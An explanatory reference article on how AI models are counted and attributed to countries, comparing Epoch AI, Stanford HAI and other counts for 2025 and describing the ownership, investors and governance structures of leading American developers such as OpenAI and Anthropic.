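# AI developers by country: companies, laboratories and open research collectives

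## What counts as an AI developer, and which country does it belong to?

An AI developer is an organisation that trains an AI model, not one that only hosts, adapts or uses it. Companies train most of the prominent models today, but universities, non-profit institutes and groups of volunteers have also trained some. Most notable models come from organisations in the United States and China, and a few from the United Kingdom, South Korea, France, Canada, Israel and elsewhere. Assigning a model to a country takes judgement, because a laboratory can have its registered office in one country, its owner in a second and its computers in a third, and the people who compile national rankings differ on which of these to use.

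### Models, training compute and open weights

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of data. For a language model, the data is text cut into short pieces called tokens.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It gives a rough idea of the size of the effort, and outsiders can often estimate it when the developer doesn't disclose it. Many such estimates come from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), a public database that underlies several of the best-known national counts. Epoch AI calculates the figure in two ways for Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in July 2023. One method counts six operations for each of the 70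 billion parameters and each of the 2 trillion training tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The other multiplies 1.72 million chip-hours by 40% of the chip's top speed, which gives 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The two results are closer than the accuracy Epoch AI generally claims for its records. It labels a record "Confident" if it trusts the figures to within a factor of three, and "Speculative" if only to within a factor of thirty.

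A developer that releases a model with open weights lets anyone download the trained parameters, often without the data or code used to produce them. Some licences allow any use, while others restrict it, for example by forbidding commercial use. Other developers keep the weights private and offer access through a website, an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model).

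### Developers, hosts, adapters and users

Once a model's weights are public, people can easily mistake its distributor for its developer. Hugging Face, which runs the main platform for sharing open-weight models, hosts more than two million of them, the great majority made by others. Many others also adapt models before they reach final users. Some fine-tune a model, training it further on narrower data, while others quantise it, storing its parameters at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper machines.

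Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's internal download logs, which cover 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other organisations' models, had the largest share of downloads at 16.4%. The Chinese company DeepSeek came second with 9.6%. This ranking credits each download to the account that published the file. The alternative is to credit the organisation that trained the base model. Longpre and colleagues regard both methods as valid and use the second for some of their analyses.

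Fine-tuning is a form of training, so the difference between developing a model and adapting one is a matter of degree. Epoch AI gives fine-tuned models their own entries and names a base model for 709 of the 3,731 models in its database. A company that spends heavily on further training of someone else's model can appear there as a developer, whereas a company that only compresses the model file hasn't done any training.

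Companies that only use AI are easier to separate from developers in principle, but the sorting takes work. In *The geography of AI firms*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) started with a commercial database of companies tagged as working in AI, big data or cloud software. They used a language model to classify each company from its description as a producer of AI, a mere user or neither, then checked the results by hand over several rounds. They kept 1,246 producers worth more than $500 million each. Most of these are still not developers in the sense used here. The study divides them into five layers (computing hardware, cloud infrastructure, data tools, models and applications), and only the models layer corresponds to organisations whose main business is training general-purpose models. A chip designer, for example, counts as an AI firm in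 the study even if it has never trained a model.

### Kinds of developer

The datasets' "industry" category includes two kinds of company. Technology companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba had large businesses in search, social media or online shopping before they trained large models, and can use the income from those businesses to pay for training. Several are hyperscalers, companies that own very large cloud data centres. Model-first companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, exist mainly to train models. They usually depend on outside investors or a parent company for money, and often on someone else for computers, which makes it harder to say who controls them.

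Universities such as Tsinghua and Stanford have long produced notable models, though companies now produce almost all new ones. Non-profit institutes are a smaller group, and the best known is the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Research collectives, such as EleutherAI and BigScience, bring together researchers from many institutions to build models outside any single company or university.

Some organisations don't fit neatly into these categories, so a dataset needs rules for classifying them. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of dependencies between AI organisations, sets out unusually explicit rules. A business counts as a company even if it does research or is state-owned. An open-source foundation counts as a non-profit unless it is explicitly an alliance or consortium, and collaboration alone does not make it one. The study also classifies the named entity without considering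 its parent, which keeps the categories clean but doesn't show who ultimately controls the entity.

### Four ties between a developer and a country

A developer's legal seat is the country where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Its ultimate owner may be in another country. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London, but its parent company is in California. A developer's researchers may work in several countries, including some where the company has no legal presence but a university colleague has joined the project. The computers that train the model may be in yet another country, in a data centre that the developer rents.

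*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study of 47 countries and territories, reduces such ties to two. "Headquarter territory" is where the firm behind an activity has its head office. "Production territory" is where the activity takes place, whoever owns it. The two can differ widely. The study divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, of which Swiss-headquartered companies supply nine, though only one is produced in Switzerland. Companies headquartered in Vietnam supply one element, while four are produced there. Liu and Turobov add that neither tie alone establishes government control. A government can summon someone from a head office or inspect a factory or data centre, yet still have little say in what the company does.

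Many data centres are operated by companies from another country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18% of them, or 48% when weighted by investment. These figures could be some way off, because they rest on public announcements up to the third quarter of 2024 and the researchers could not identify an operator for about half the projects. Whatever the true share, a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own nationals abroad, including companies, so two governments can have a claim on the same data centre.

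A common compromise for Chinese companies using computing power in South-East Asia is to train a model in a data centre abroad and run the finished model at home, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, alleged that Moonshot AI had trained its model on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand. By November, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia chip capacity outside China because they feared tighter American restrictions. If the allegation is right, Thailand was the production territory for one of the most capable open-weight models of the year, although no ranking by developer would credit Thailand with it.

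Some information about where models are trained is available. DataHub's *All AI Models*, which reproduces the column headings of Epoch AI's database, has fields for the training data centre and the cloud vendor as well as the organisation's country. The national counts use only the organisation's country.

### How Epoch AI builds its list

Since so many rankings draw on Epoch AI's data, its rules deserve a close look. They work in stages.

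To be included in Epoch AI's database, a model must be reliably documented as existing, have a component that learns from data, and have been trained. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a 1951 machine that was one of the first neural learning systems, meets these criteria, but a theoretical treatise on the same kind of system does not, because nobody trained anything for it.

The next step is to mark some models as notable. Any one of these is enough:

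- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million monthly active users;
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, normally shown on a recognised benchmark;
- historical significance;
- comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

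The cost threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model to date. If that model had cost $500 million, a developer would need to spend $5 million on a new model for it to qualify on cost alone. The last criterion allows discretion, and the first has changed, although one passage on Epoch AI's main data page still gives the threshold as 1,000 citations. When a developer releases a family of related models, Epoch AI prefers to list the version that used the most compute, so publishing one model in ten sizes does not automatically raise a company's rank. Epoch AI classes about 30% of the models in its database as notable. Coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018, and less prominent releases can take months to appear.

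Epoch AI records the organisations that created each model and the country associated with each organisation, so a joint project can have several countries. It also has a "Multinational" label for organisations associated with more than one country. The definition does not specify whether a foreign owner, a foreign office or both would qualify a company for this label. Epoch AI lists Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as three separate organisations.

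A model's sector label depends on where its authors work. Companies count as "Industry" and universities as "Academia". When at least 30% of the authors come from each, the model is an industry-academia collaboration, leaning towards one or the other. A model with seven company authors and three university authors is therefore a collaboration, but one with eight and two is not. Only authorship counts, so a company that supplies all the computing but two of the ten authors does not reach the threshold either. Epoch AI has separate labels for non-profits and research collectives, but in Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, any combination of sectors with fewer than 20 notable models goes into "Other".

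The term "frontier" is less settled. Epoch AI's overview page and main data page define frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute at release, but its definitions of individual data fields use the top 5. A model that ranked seventh at release therefore meets one definition but not the other. According to a May 2025 changelog entry, Epoch AI had clarified the criterion, but both numbers remain in use. Either standard is relative, so it rises as models grow. The threshold for "large-scale" models, by contrast, is fixed at more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute, which Llama 2 70B had already exceeded in 2023.

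Other researchers use "frontier" even more loosely. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses Epoch AI's data to count 164 "frontier" models for 2025, although Epoch AI itself flags only 138 models as frontier across all years. Akimitsu's sample is probably close to the large-scale set. The choice of sample changes which country leads. China leads the United States by 79 models to 68 in Akimitsu's sample, but the United States leads by 50 to 30 in a count of notable models for the same year.

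### When one author is enough

That second count comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. It starts from Epoch AI's notable models as of 12 February 2026, but states a different rule for assigning them to countries. A model belongs to a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works for an institution there. One model can therefore count for several countries, so the national figures can add up to more than the number of models. The rule ignores ownership, although Stanford HAI's separate tally of organisations counts DeepMind's work under Google.

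The rule gives generous credit for international research, but it is hard to apply to the way companies now release models, because many come with an announcement and no list of authors. Epoch AI has author names for 73% of its models and the organisation's country for 98%, but it has no column for where each author works. The published figures also don't fit the stated rule well. Stanford HAI credits the United Kingdom with one notable model in 2025, although Google, which has a large laboratory in London, released twelve that year. If one London author were enough, the British figure ought to be higher. The most likely explanation is that the figures follow the country Epoch AI assigns to the organisation more closely than the footnote implies.

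Other sources handle double counting differently. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* describes its figures as based on the location of the authors' "primary organization", but its processing note allows one model to count for several countries. Poleg, who charts national shares of training compute, divides each model's compute equally among its countries so that it is counted only once. Longpre and colleagues use the headquarters of the organisation that published the model. They label groups without a national base "Online" or "International", and individual contributors "Individual", partly to protect their privacy.

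### One model, several countries

Suppose a company in London, owned by a parent in California, releases a notable model. Twenty-nine of the thirty authors work in the London office and one at the University of Toronto. The parent's data centre in Iowa supplied the computers. The model counts as industry because one academic in thirty is far below the 30% threshold. The country assigned to it depends on the source.

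| Source | What it goes by | Country credited |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Countries of the developing organisations | United Kingdom, plus Canada if the university is listed as a co-developer; possibly "Multinational" because of the parent |
| Stanford HAI, by country | Workplace of any author | United Kingdom and Canada, one model each |
| Stanford HAI, by organisation | Parent company, if treated like DeepMind | None directly, but the model goes to the Californian firm |
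| Our World in Data | Primary organisation, or all affiliated institutions | United Kingdom, or United Kingdom and Canada |
| Poleg | Equal split among the countries in Epoch AI's data | Half to the United Kingdom and half to Canada, if both are listed |
| Longpre and colleagues | Headquarters of the publishing organisation | United Kingdom |
| Rishabh and Shreeti, financial data | Ultimate parent company, if listed on a stock exchange | United States |
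| Liu and Turobov | Head office and place of production, separately | United Kingdom for the laboratory; United States for the data centre |

The oddest result is Canada's. If the model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and Epoch AI lists the university, Poleg's method gives Canada half of that compute because of one author, and gives the United States none, even though the owner and the machines are both there. If one engineer in the parent company's California office were added as an author, Stanford HAI's rule would add the United States as a third country. Moving the training from Iowa to Norway would not change any of the model counts.

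## How many notable models does each country produce?

The United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight, according to the corrected edition of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's list as of 22 April 2026. The report's chapter *Research and Development* (2026), as first published on 13 April, gave 50, 30 and five, based on data from 12 February.

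| Country or territory | First edition | Corrected edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| Canada | 1 | 1 |
| France | 1 | 1 |
| Hong Kong | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | not shown | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 1 |

Israel appears in neither edition's chart, but Stanford HAI charts only selected places, so Israeli organisations may still have produced notable models. In the first edition, the national figures add up to 89 but the list had 95 models, so at least six came from places outside the chart or had no country on record. Israel, Canada, Saudi Arabia and South Korea each had one model in the first published count for 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Listed Among 'Notable AI Models'... Regains Pride but Faces Investment Decline* (2025).

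South Korea's 2025 figure rose after its science ministry found omissions in the first edition and asked for further checks (DigitalToday, 2026). The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) attributes four of the eight models in the revised count to LG AI Research and one each to Upstage, NC AI, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud. LG had four in both editions, so the three additions came from the other companies. Five of the eight models came from a government programme to build domestic foundation models, which gave the ministry a reason to check the list. Counts for countries whose governments don't check may have unreported omissions.

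The other changes are harder to trace. The national figures rose by a total of 18 between the two editions, while the number of models rose by only seven, from 95 to 102. Seven new models could hardly account for that increase, even if several were joint projects, so Epoch AI probably also added or changed the country for some models already on its list. The ratio between the two leaders stayed at about 1.7 American models for every Chinese one.

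These totals keep growing after publication, so the fairest way to look for a trend is to compare each year's first published count. Fudan University, in a commentary on the 2026 report, gives 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023. For 2024, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025) lists 40 American models, 15 Chinese and three European. The 2025 count is 50 American and 30 Chinese, so the American lead shrank from about four to one to less than two to one in two years. Changes to Epoch AI's notability criteria may explain part of this shift, but probably not all of it.

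### Companies and universities

OpenAI and Google together have 34 of the 102 models for 2025. The table lists every organisation with at least two, and its total since 2014 if it ranks among the top twenty for that period.

| Organisation | 2025 | 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 | 60 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 14 | 193 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 25 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 13 |
| xAI | 5 | – |
| DeepSeek | 4 | – |
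| LG AI Research | 4 | – |
| Meta | 4 | 87 |
| Tsinghua University | 4 | 26 |
| ByteDance | 3 | 10 |
| Moonshot AI | 3 | – |
| Nvidia | 3 | 30 |
| University of Illinois | 3 | – |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 3 | – |
| MiniMax | 2 | – |
| Shanghai AI Lab | 2 | – |

The Allen Institute for AI, Ant Group, Baidu and a Shenzhen research institute of the Chinese University of Hong Kong had one model each. The first edition listed 19 models for OpenAI and 12 for Google that year. Its totals since 2014 were 191 for Google, 86 for Meta and 59 for OpenAI.

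The American lead depends on very few companies. Without OpenAI and Google, the United States would have about 25 notable models for 2025, fewer than China. Some of the leading developers are recent arrivals. OpenAI released a third of its notable models in 2025, and Anthropic more than half. By contrast, Google released most of its 193 before 2025, and Microsoft, which ranks fourth since 2014 with 42, is not among the leading organisations for 2025.

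Companies produced 93 of the year's 102 models, or 91.2%. In the first edition, the figure was 87 of 95, or 91.6%. Universities working without companies produced two models, industry-academia collaborations five, and other kinds of organisation two. Tsinghua and Illinois together have seven credits, more than the two models in the academic category, so universities now appear on the list mostly as partners in other organisations' projects.

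Industry's share of notable models grew throughout the past decade, according to Stanford HAI, with the sharpest recent rise between 2023 and 2024, from 60% to nearly 90%. Nine universities still rank among the twenty most productive organisations for 2014–2025, led by Stanford and Tsinghua with 26 models each and Carnegie Mellon with 25. Mumanyi (2025), in the Kenyan newspaper *The Star*, reported that academia had produced no notable models in 2024. That count may rise, because academic models often lack the large budget or user base that would qualify them as notable, and they can take years to collect enough citations. Figures for the most recent years therefore probably understate what universities contribute, but a few late additions would not close the gap of 93 to two between industry and academia.

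### Why another count puts China first

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu counts 79 models from China and 68 from the United States for 2025, or 48% and 41% of the total. Akimitsu and Stanford HAI both use data from Epoch AI, but Akimitsu calls the models "frontier" and doesn't name the Epoch AI file they come from.

Of Epoch AI's files, only the large-scale one fits the size of Akimitsu's sample, allowing for a little growth between March and July. His yearly samples for 2022 to 2026 are 30, 121, 168, 164 and 23, a total of 506. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a student report at the University of Calgary, recorded the file sizes in March 2026 as 137 frontier models, 491 large-scale models, 981 notable models and 3,237 models in all. The frontier file is far too small. The notable file has 91 models for 2022, three times Akimitsu's number, and the full database has 946 for 2024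 alone.

A model enters the large-scale file on training compute alone, regardless of how widely it is cited or used. Reaching the threshold of 10²³ FLOP costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, according to Our World in Data, which can be well below the $1 million needed to be notable on cost. A language model that cost $400,000, set no record and attracted few users would therefore count as large-scale but not as notable. Such models are common. When Malik matched the files by model name, only 157 of the 491 large-scale models were also in the notable file.

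For 2025, the American total rises from 59 on the notable list to 68 on the large-scale one, while the Chinese total rises from 35 to 79. Akimitsu's data are about three months newer, which explains some of the increase but not why so much of it is Chinese. The simplest explanation is that many Chinese organisations train fairly large models that don't meet the notability criteria. Many models fall outside such a list. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 mainline open language models from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, about 1.5 times as many as all the notable models of every kind that Epoch AI had listed from 1950 onward.

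Epoch AI's search for large-scale models may also favour China. Our World in Data says the search covers model repositories, company announcements and non-English media, with particular attention to Chinese sources. This corrects for a tendency to overlook Chinese work, but it also gives a minor Chinese model a better chance of inclusion than a similar one from a country whose media received less attention.

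The count also depends on what developers disclose. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their largest models, which makes their training compute harder to estimate. Many Chinese developers release open weights, which reveal at least the parameter count. Epoch AI can sometimes infer compute from benchmark scores. When it can't confirm that a model passed 10²³ FLOP, it puts the model in a separate table, and it may miss secretive projects altogether. Some of China's lead in this count could therefore reflect openness about models rather than a larger number of them, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

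Malik's *70 Years of AI* attributes two-thirds of the models in Epoch AI's actual frontier file to the United States, 7% to the United Kingdom and 4% to China. These shares cover every year since the 1950s, including decades when Chinese organisations trained hardly any large models, so they reveal little about 2025. The word "frontier" can also be misleading, because one writer uses it for this file and another for a file that China leads.

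In 2025, China led the count of large-scale models, which is the better measure of who trains sizeable models at all. The United States led in notable models, the better count for comparing whose models stood out by record, use or cost.

### What the 2026 figures can show

Epoch AI updates its database continually, so any count for 2026 is incomplete. Akimitsu's sample has 23 large-scale models for the year through July. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 40, a quarter of the 2025 figure. Delay is a much more likely cause than a real decline that large, since Epoch AI aims to add major models within about two weeks but adds others only in periodic reviews. Malik's copy of the full database shows the same effect. In March 2026, it had 946 models from 2024 and only 538 from 2025.

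The delay affects countries unequally because well-known laboratories get their entries first, while less prominent developers wait for a later review. An early count will therefore tend to overstate the share of the countries with the most famous companies. Akimitsu treats the 2026 figures as provisional and considers 23 models too few to estimate a full-year share.

Our World in Data charts the cumulative number of large-scale systems since 2019, so a missing model lowers a country's total but can't create a false slump. Its version with data to 13 May 2026 carries a warning that the year is incomplete, and each country's latest total is best read as a minimum. Data from a partial year can establish that a country has entered the list for the first time, but not that one country has overtaken another.

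### Limits of counting models

Stanford HAI warns that the list of notable models is selected by hand and is not a census. Late additions alone can substantially change a year's total. R&D World, quoting the 2025 edition, gives 61 notable models for 2024, while the 2026 edition gives 98. The corrected 2026 edition is also inconsistent. Its overview still describes a fall in 2025, based on an earlier total of 95, but its chart now shows a rise from 98 to 102.

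The count excludes models that companies keep secret, because Epoch AI needs reliable evidence that a model exists. It can include models that a company announces but doesn't release, and Stanford HAI has an "unreleased" category for models that only the developer or selected partners can use. Two companies that do the same amount of work can therefore have different totals if only one announces its internal models.

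A country's total depends on its companies' release habits as well as their research. Epoch AI avoids listing every size of a model, but later versions can qualify separately. For instance, LG's EXAONE Deep and EXAONE 4.0 belong to the same family and both have 32 billion parameters, yet each adds one to South Korea's total. A company that releases a year of improvements in four steps may get four entries instead of the one it would get for a single release.

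Every model also counts equally toward its country's total, regardless of how much compute or money it took to train. Across the whole database, Malik found that the most compute-intensive model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 145,000 times the median. Recorded training costs, available for only 224 models, range from $3.90 to about $388 million. The notability criteria exclude many of the smallest models, but a small model can still qualify through citations or a benchmark record.

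## Which American organisations develop frontier AI, and who controls them?

Eight American companies train most of the country's best-known models. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, all have other large businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic focus mainly on models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or both, so the eight are not fully independent of one another.

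Private money pays for nearly all American frontier AI development. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, federal spending on non-defence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI was more than $109 billion in 2024.

The table is current as of late 2026. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

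| Developer | Legal form and control | Main models | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company whose founders hold most votes | Gemini | Only the smaller Gemma models |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | GPT | Only the gpt-oss models |
| Anthropic | Listed public benefit corporation; a trust elects most directors, and the founders hold most other votes | Claude | No |
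| Meta | Listed company; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes | Muse, which followed Llama | Llama yes, Muse not at its launch |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | Grok | Some older versions |
| Microsoft | Listed company without a controlling shareholder | MAI | Only the smaller Phi models |
| Amazon | Listed company without a controlling shareholder | Nova | No |
| Nvidia | Listed company without a controlling shareholder | Nemotron | Yes |

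### Companies that fund models from other business

Google does more of the work itself than any of the others. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, owns the data centres that hold them, and sells the resulting Gemini models to businesses and through its own products. Its laboratory, Google DeepMind, began as a British company. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google divides its chips among DeepMind, other internal uses and outside cloud customers.

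Meta has no cloud business. Besides training models, it uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on its social networks, and that work probably earns it a lot of money. Even so, Meta rents extra capacity from Google and from CoreWeave, a newer company that specialises in AI data centres.

xAI has moved from one group to the other. According to Epoch AI, it was the only major model-first developer that owned most of its computing power, though outside investors had a share in some of its data centres. SpaceX bought it in February 2026, and xAI can now draw on the income from rocket launches and satellite internet. Some writers still class it with OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits its origins better than its present finances.

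Microsoft and Amazon matter more as suppliers and investors than as developers. Both train large models, but in early 2026 Epoch AI judged Google's and Meta's laboratories to be much more advanced than theirs. Microsoft has had less need to catch up because it can use OpenAI's models until 2032, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. This may help explain why Microsoft is no longer among the leaders in the count of notable models.

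Nvidia's main business is selling chips to nearly every other organisation in the table. It gives away the weights of its Nemotron models, which makes commercial sense because it earns more when other people run models.

### Who owns OpenAI and Anthropic

At the end of March 2026, OpenAI completed a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) lists Amazon as the largest investor with $50 billion, followed by Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank with $30 billion each. Amazon owes $35 billion of its commitment only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone.

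SoftBank paid its $30 billion in three equal instalments, in April, July and October. By November it had invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI and held about 13% of the company, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). A Japanese company is therefore one of the largest owners of the most prolific American developer, and counting models by country would not show this.

Microsoft probably still owns around a quarter of OpenAI, though its exact share is uncertain. It held roughly 27% in October 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI completes its restructuring*. In a later funding round, OpenAI sold new shares worth $122 billion, or about 14% of a company valued at $852 billion. An investor with 27% who bought none of them would own about 23% once Amazon had paid in full. Microsoft joined the round, but Verdict reported that it had not disclosed how much it invested.

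The non-profit OpenAI Foundation is another large owner. Its interests were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* puts the stake at more than $180 billion after the 2026 funding, or about a fifth of the company. The foundation's control comes from a special class of stock, so it does not depend on the size of this stake.

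Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in shares without ordinary votes. Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into more shares under certain conditions, and converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%.

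### Investors that are also suppliers and competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their money from companies that also supply their computers and, in most cases, sell competing models.

| Investor | Ties to OpenAI | Ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion invested; supplies two gigawatts of computing capacity on its own chips | 14.6% of shares; rents it computers and resells Claude |
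| Google | Not a main investor in the 2026 round | 13.4% of shares; rents it computers and resells Claude |
| Microsoft | 27% in October 2025, since diluted; rents it computers | Bought shares in November 2026; resells Claude |
| Nvidia | $30 billion invested in 2026; its chips provide five gigawatts of planned capacity | Bought shares in November 2026 |
| SoftBank | About 13% | Not a main investor |

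Much of the money that cloud companies invest in AI developers comes back to them as rent for computing capacity. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Lichtenberg puts the two companies' total investment in Anthropic at about $51 billion, so the promised rent is roughly four and a half times as large. It averages about $28 billion a year over the contracts. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At that pace, the two contracts would take about two-fifths of its revenue.

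Anthropic has also committed to $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure, according to its October filing, cited in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Commitments this large make it hard for the company to slow its sales or change its suppliers.

The cloud companies also sell Claude to many of Anthropic's customers. A business can use its existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which collects the payment and keeps a fee. These sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). They made up 44% in the first nine months of 2026, slightly less than in the same months of 2025.

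Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these partners can see its prices and commercial terms, might learn things that help their own models, and might put their own need for computers first. It calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios in November that the stakes create the kind of deep conflicts that had worried regulators.

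The tally of notable models counts each company separately, so it does not show these ties. Google's and Anthropic's models do belong in separate counts, since Google has no ordinary vote at Anthropic and the two compete for many of the same customers. But Google profits when Anthropic does well, and its decisions about its data centres could affect how quickly Anthropic trains its next model. Amazon and Nvidia have money in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they stand to gain whichever is ahead.

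The dependence runs both ways, and it has loosened in OpenAI's case. OpenAI used to rely on Microsoft under partly exclusive terms. The two companies relaxed some of these terms in October 2025 and amended or ended others in April 2026, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). OpenAI now also uses Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. A developer with several suppliers can use one's offer to bargain with another, if the suppliers have spare capacity.

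### Founders with most of the votes

In an ordinary listed company, shareholders elect the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia work roughly like this. Each share has one vote and nobody holds a majority, so a large enough group of investors could replace the board.

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX give their founders shares with extra votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, so they can overrule its management if they agree with each other. Neither is chief executive. Zuckerberg at Meta and Musk at SpaceX each hold a majority alone and also run the company, so the other shareholders can object but cannot overrule them. Neither company has a body like OpenAI's foundation that can choose the directors without the chief executive's consent.

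Such arrangements have become common. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found more than one class of stock at 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025. Large investors have opposed these arrangements for years but still want to own the companies that use them.

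### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025, when the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the original non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) set the terms on which the California Attorney General did not object to the change. This memorandum of understanding gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors for as long as the foundation holds a special class of stock, which only that board can decide to give up.

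Accounts differ on whether the foundation alone can remove directors. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes it as having the sole power to appoint and remove them. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by critics of OpenAI's original plan, calls the right to remove them non-exclusive. The California text supports the critics, because it uses "sole" for appointment but not for removal. Other shareholders might therefore be able to dismiss a director, although only the foundation could choose the replacement.

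The foundation also has more direct power over safety through its safety and security committee, which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if it meets the company's own risk thresholds. Delaware's attorney general also barred the corporation's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. On paper, this is stricter than the usual requirement that public benefit corporations balance competing interests.

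The people who apply these rules are not very independent of the company they supervise. Transformer reported when the restructuring took effect that nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, and that the foundation's members largely deferred to the chief executive, Sam Altman.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, alleging that he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, recalls that he returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had voted against him left. The board had the legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not make the decision last, because the company needed its staff and investors more than those directors.

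### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its seven co-founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026, sets out five classes of stock. Anthropic's Class N stock has almost no votes, unlike OpenAI's stock of the same name, which gives the OpenAI foundation its control.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
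| A | Public shareholders, co-founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | No |

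The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep Anthropic's public purpose from giving way to profit. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. Four of the five seats were filled in October 2026. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

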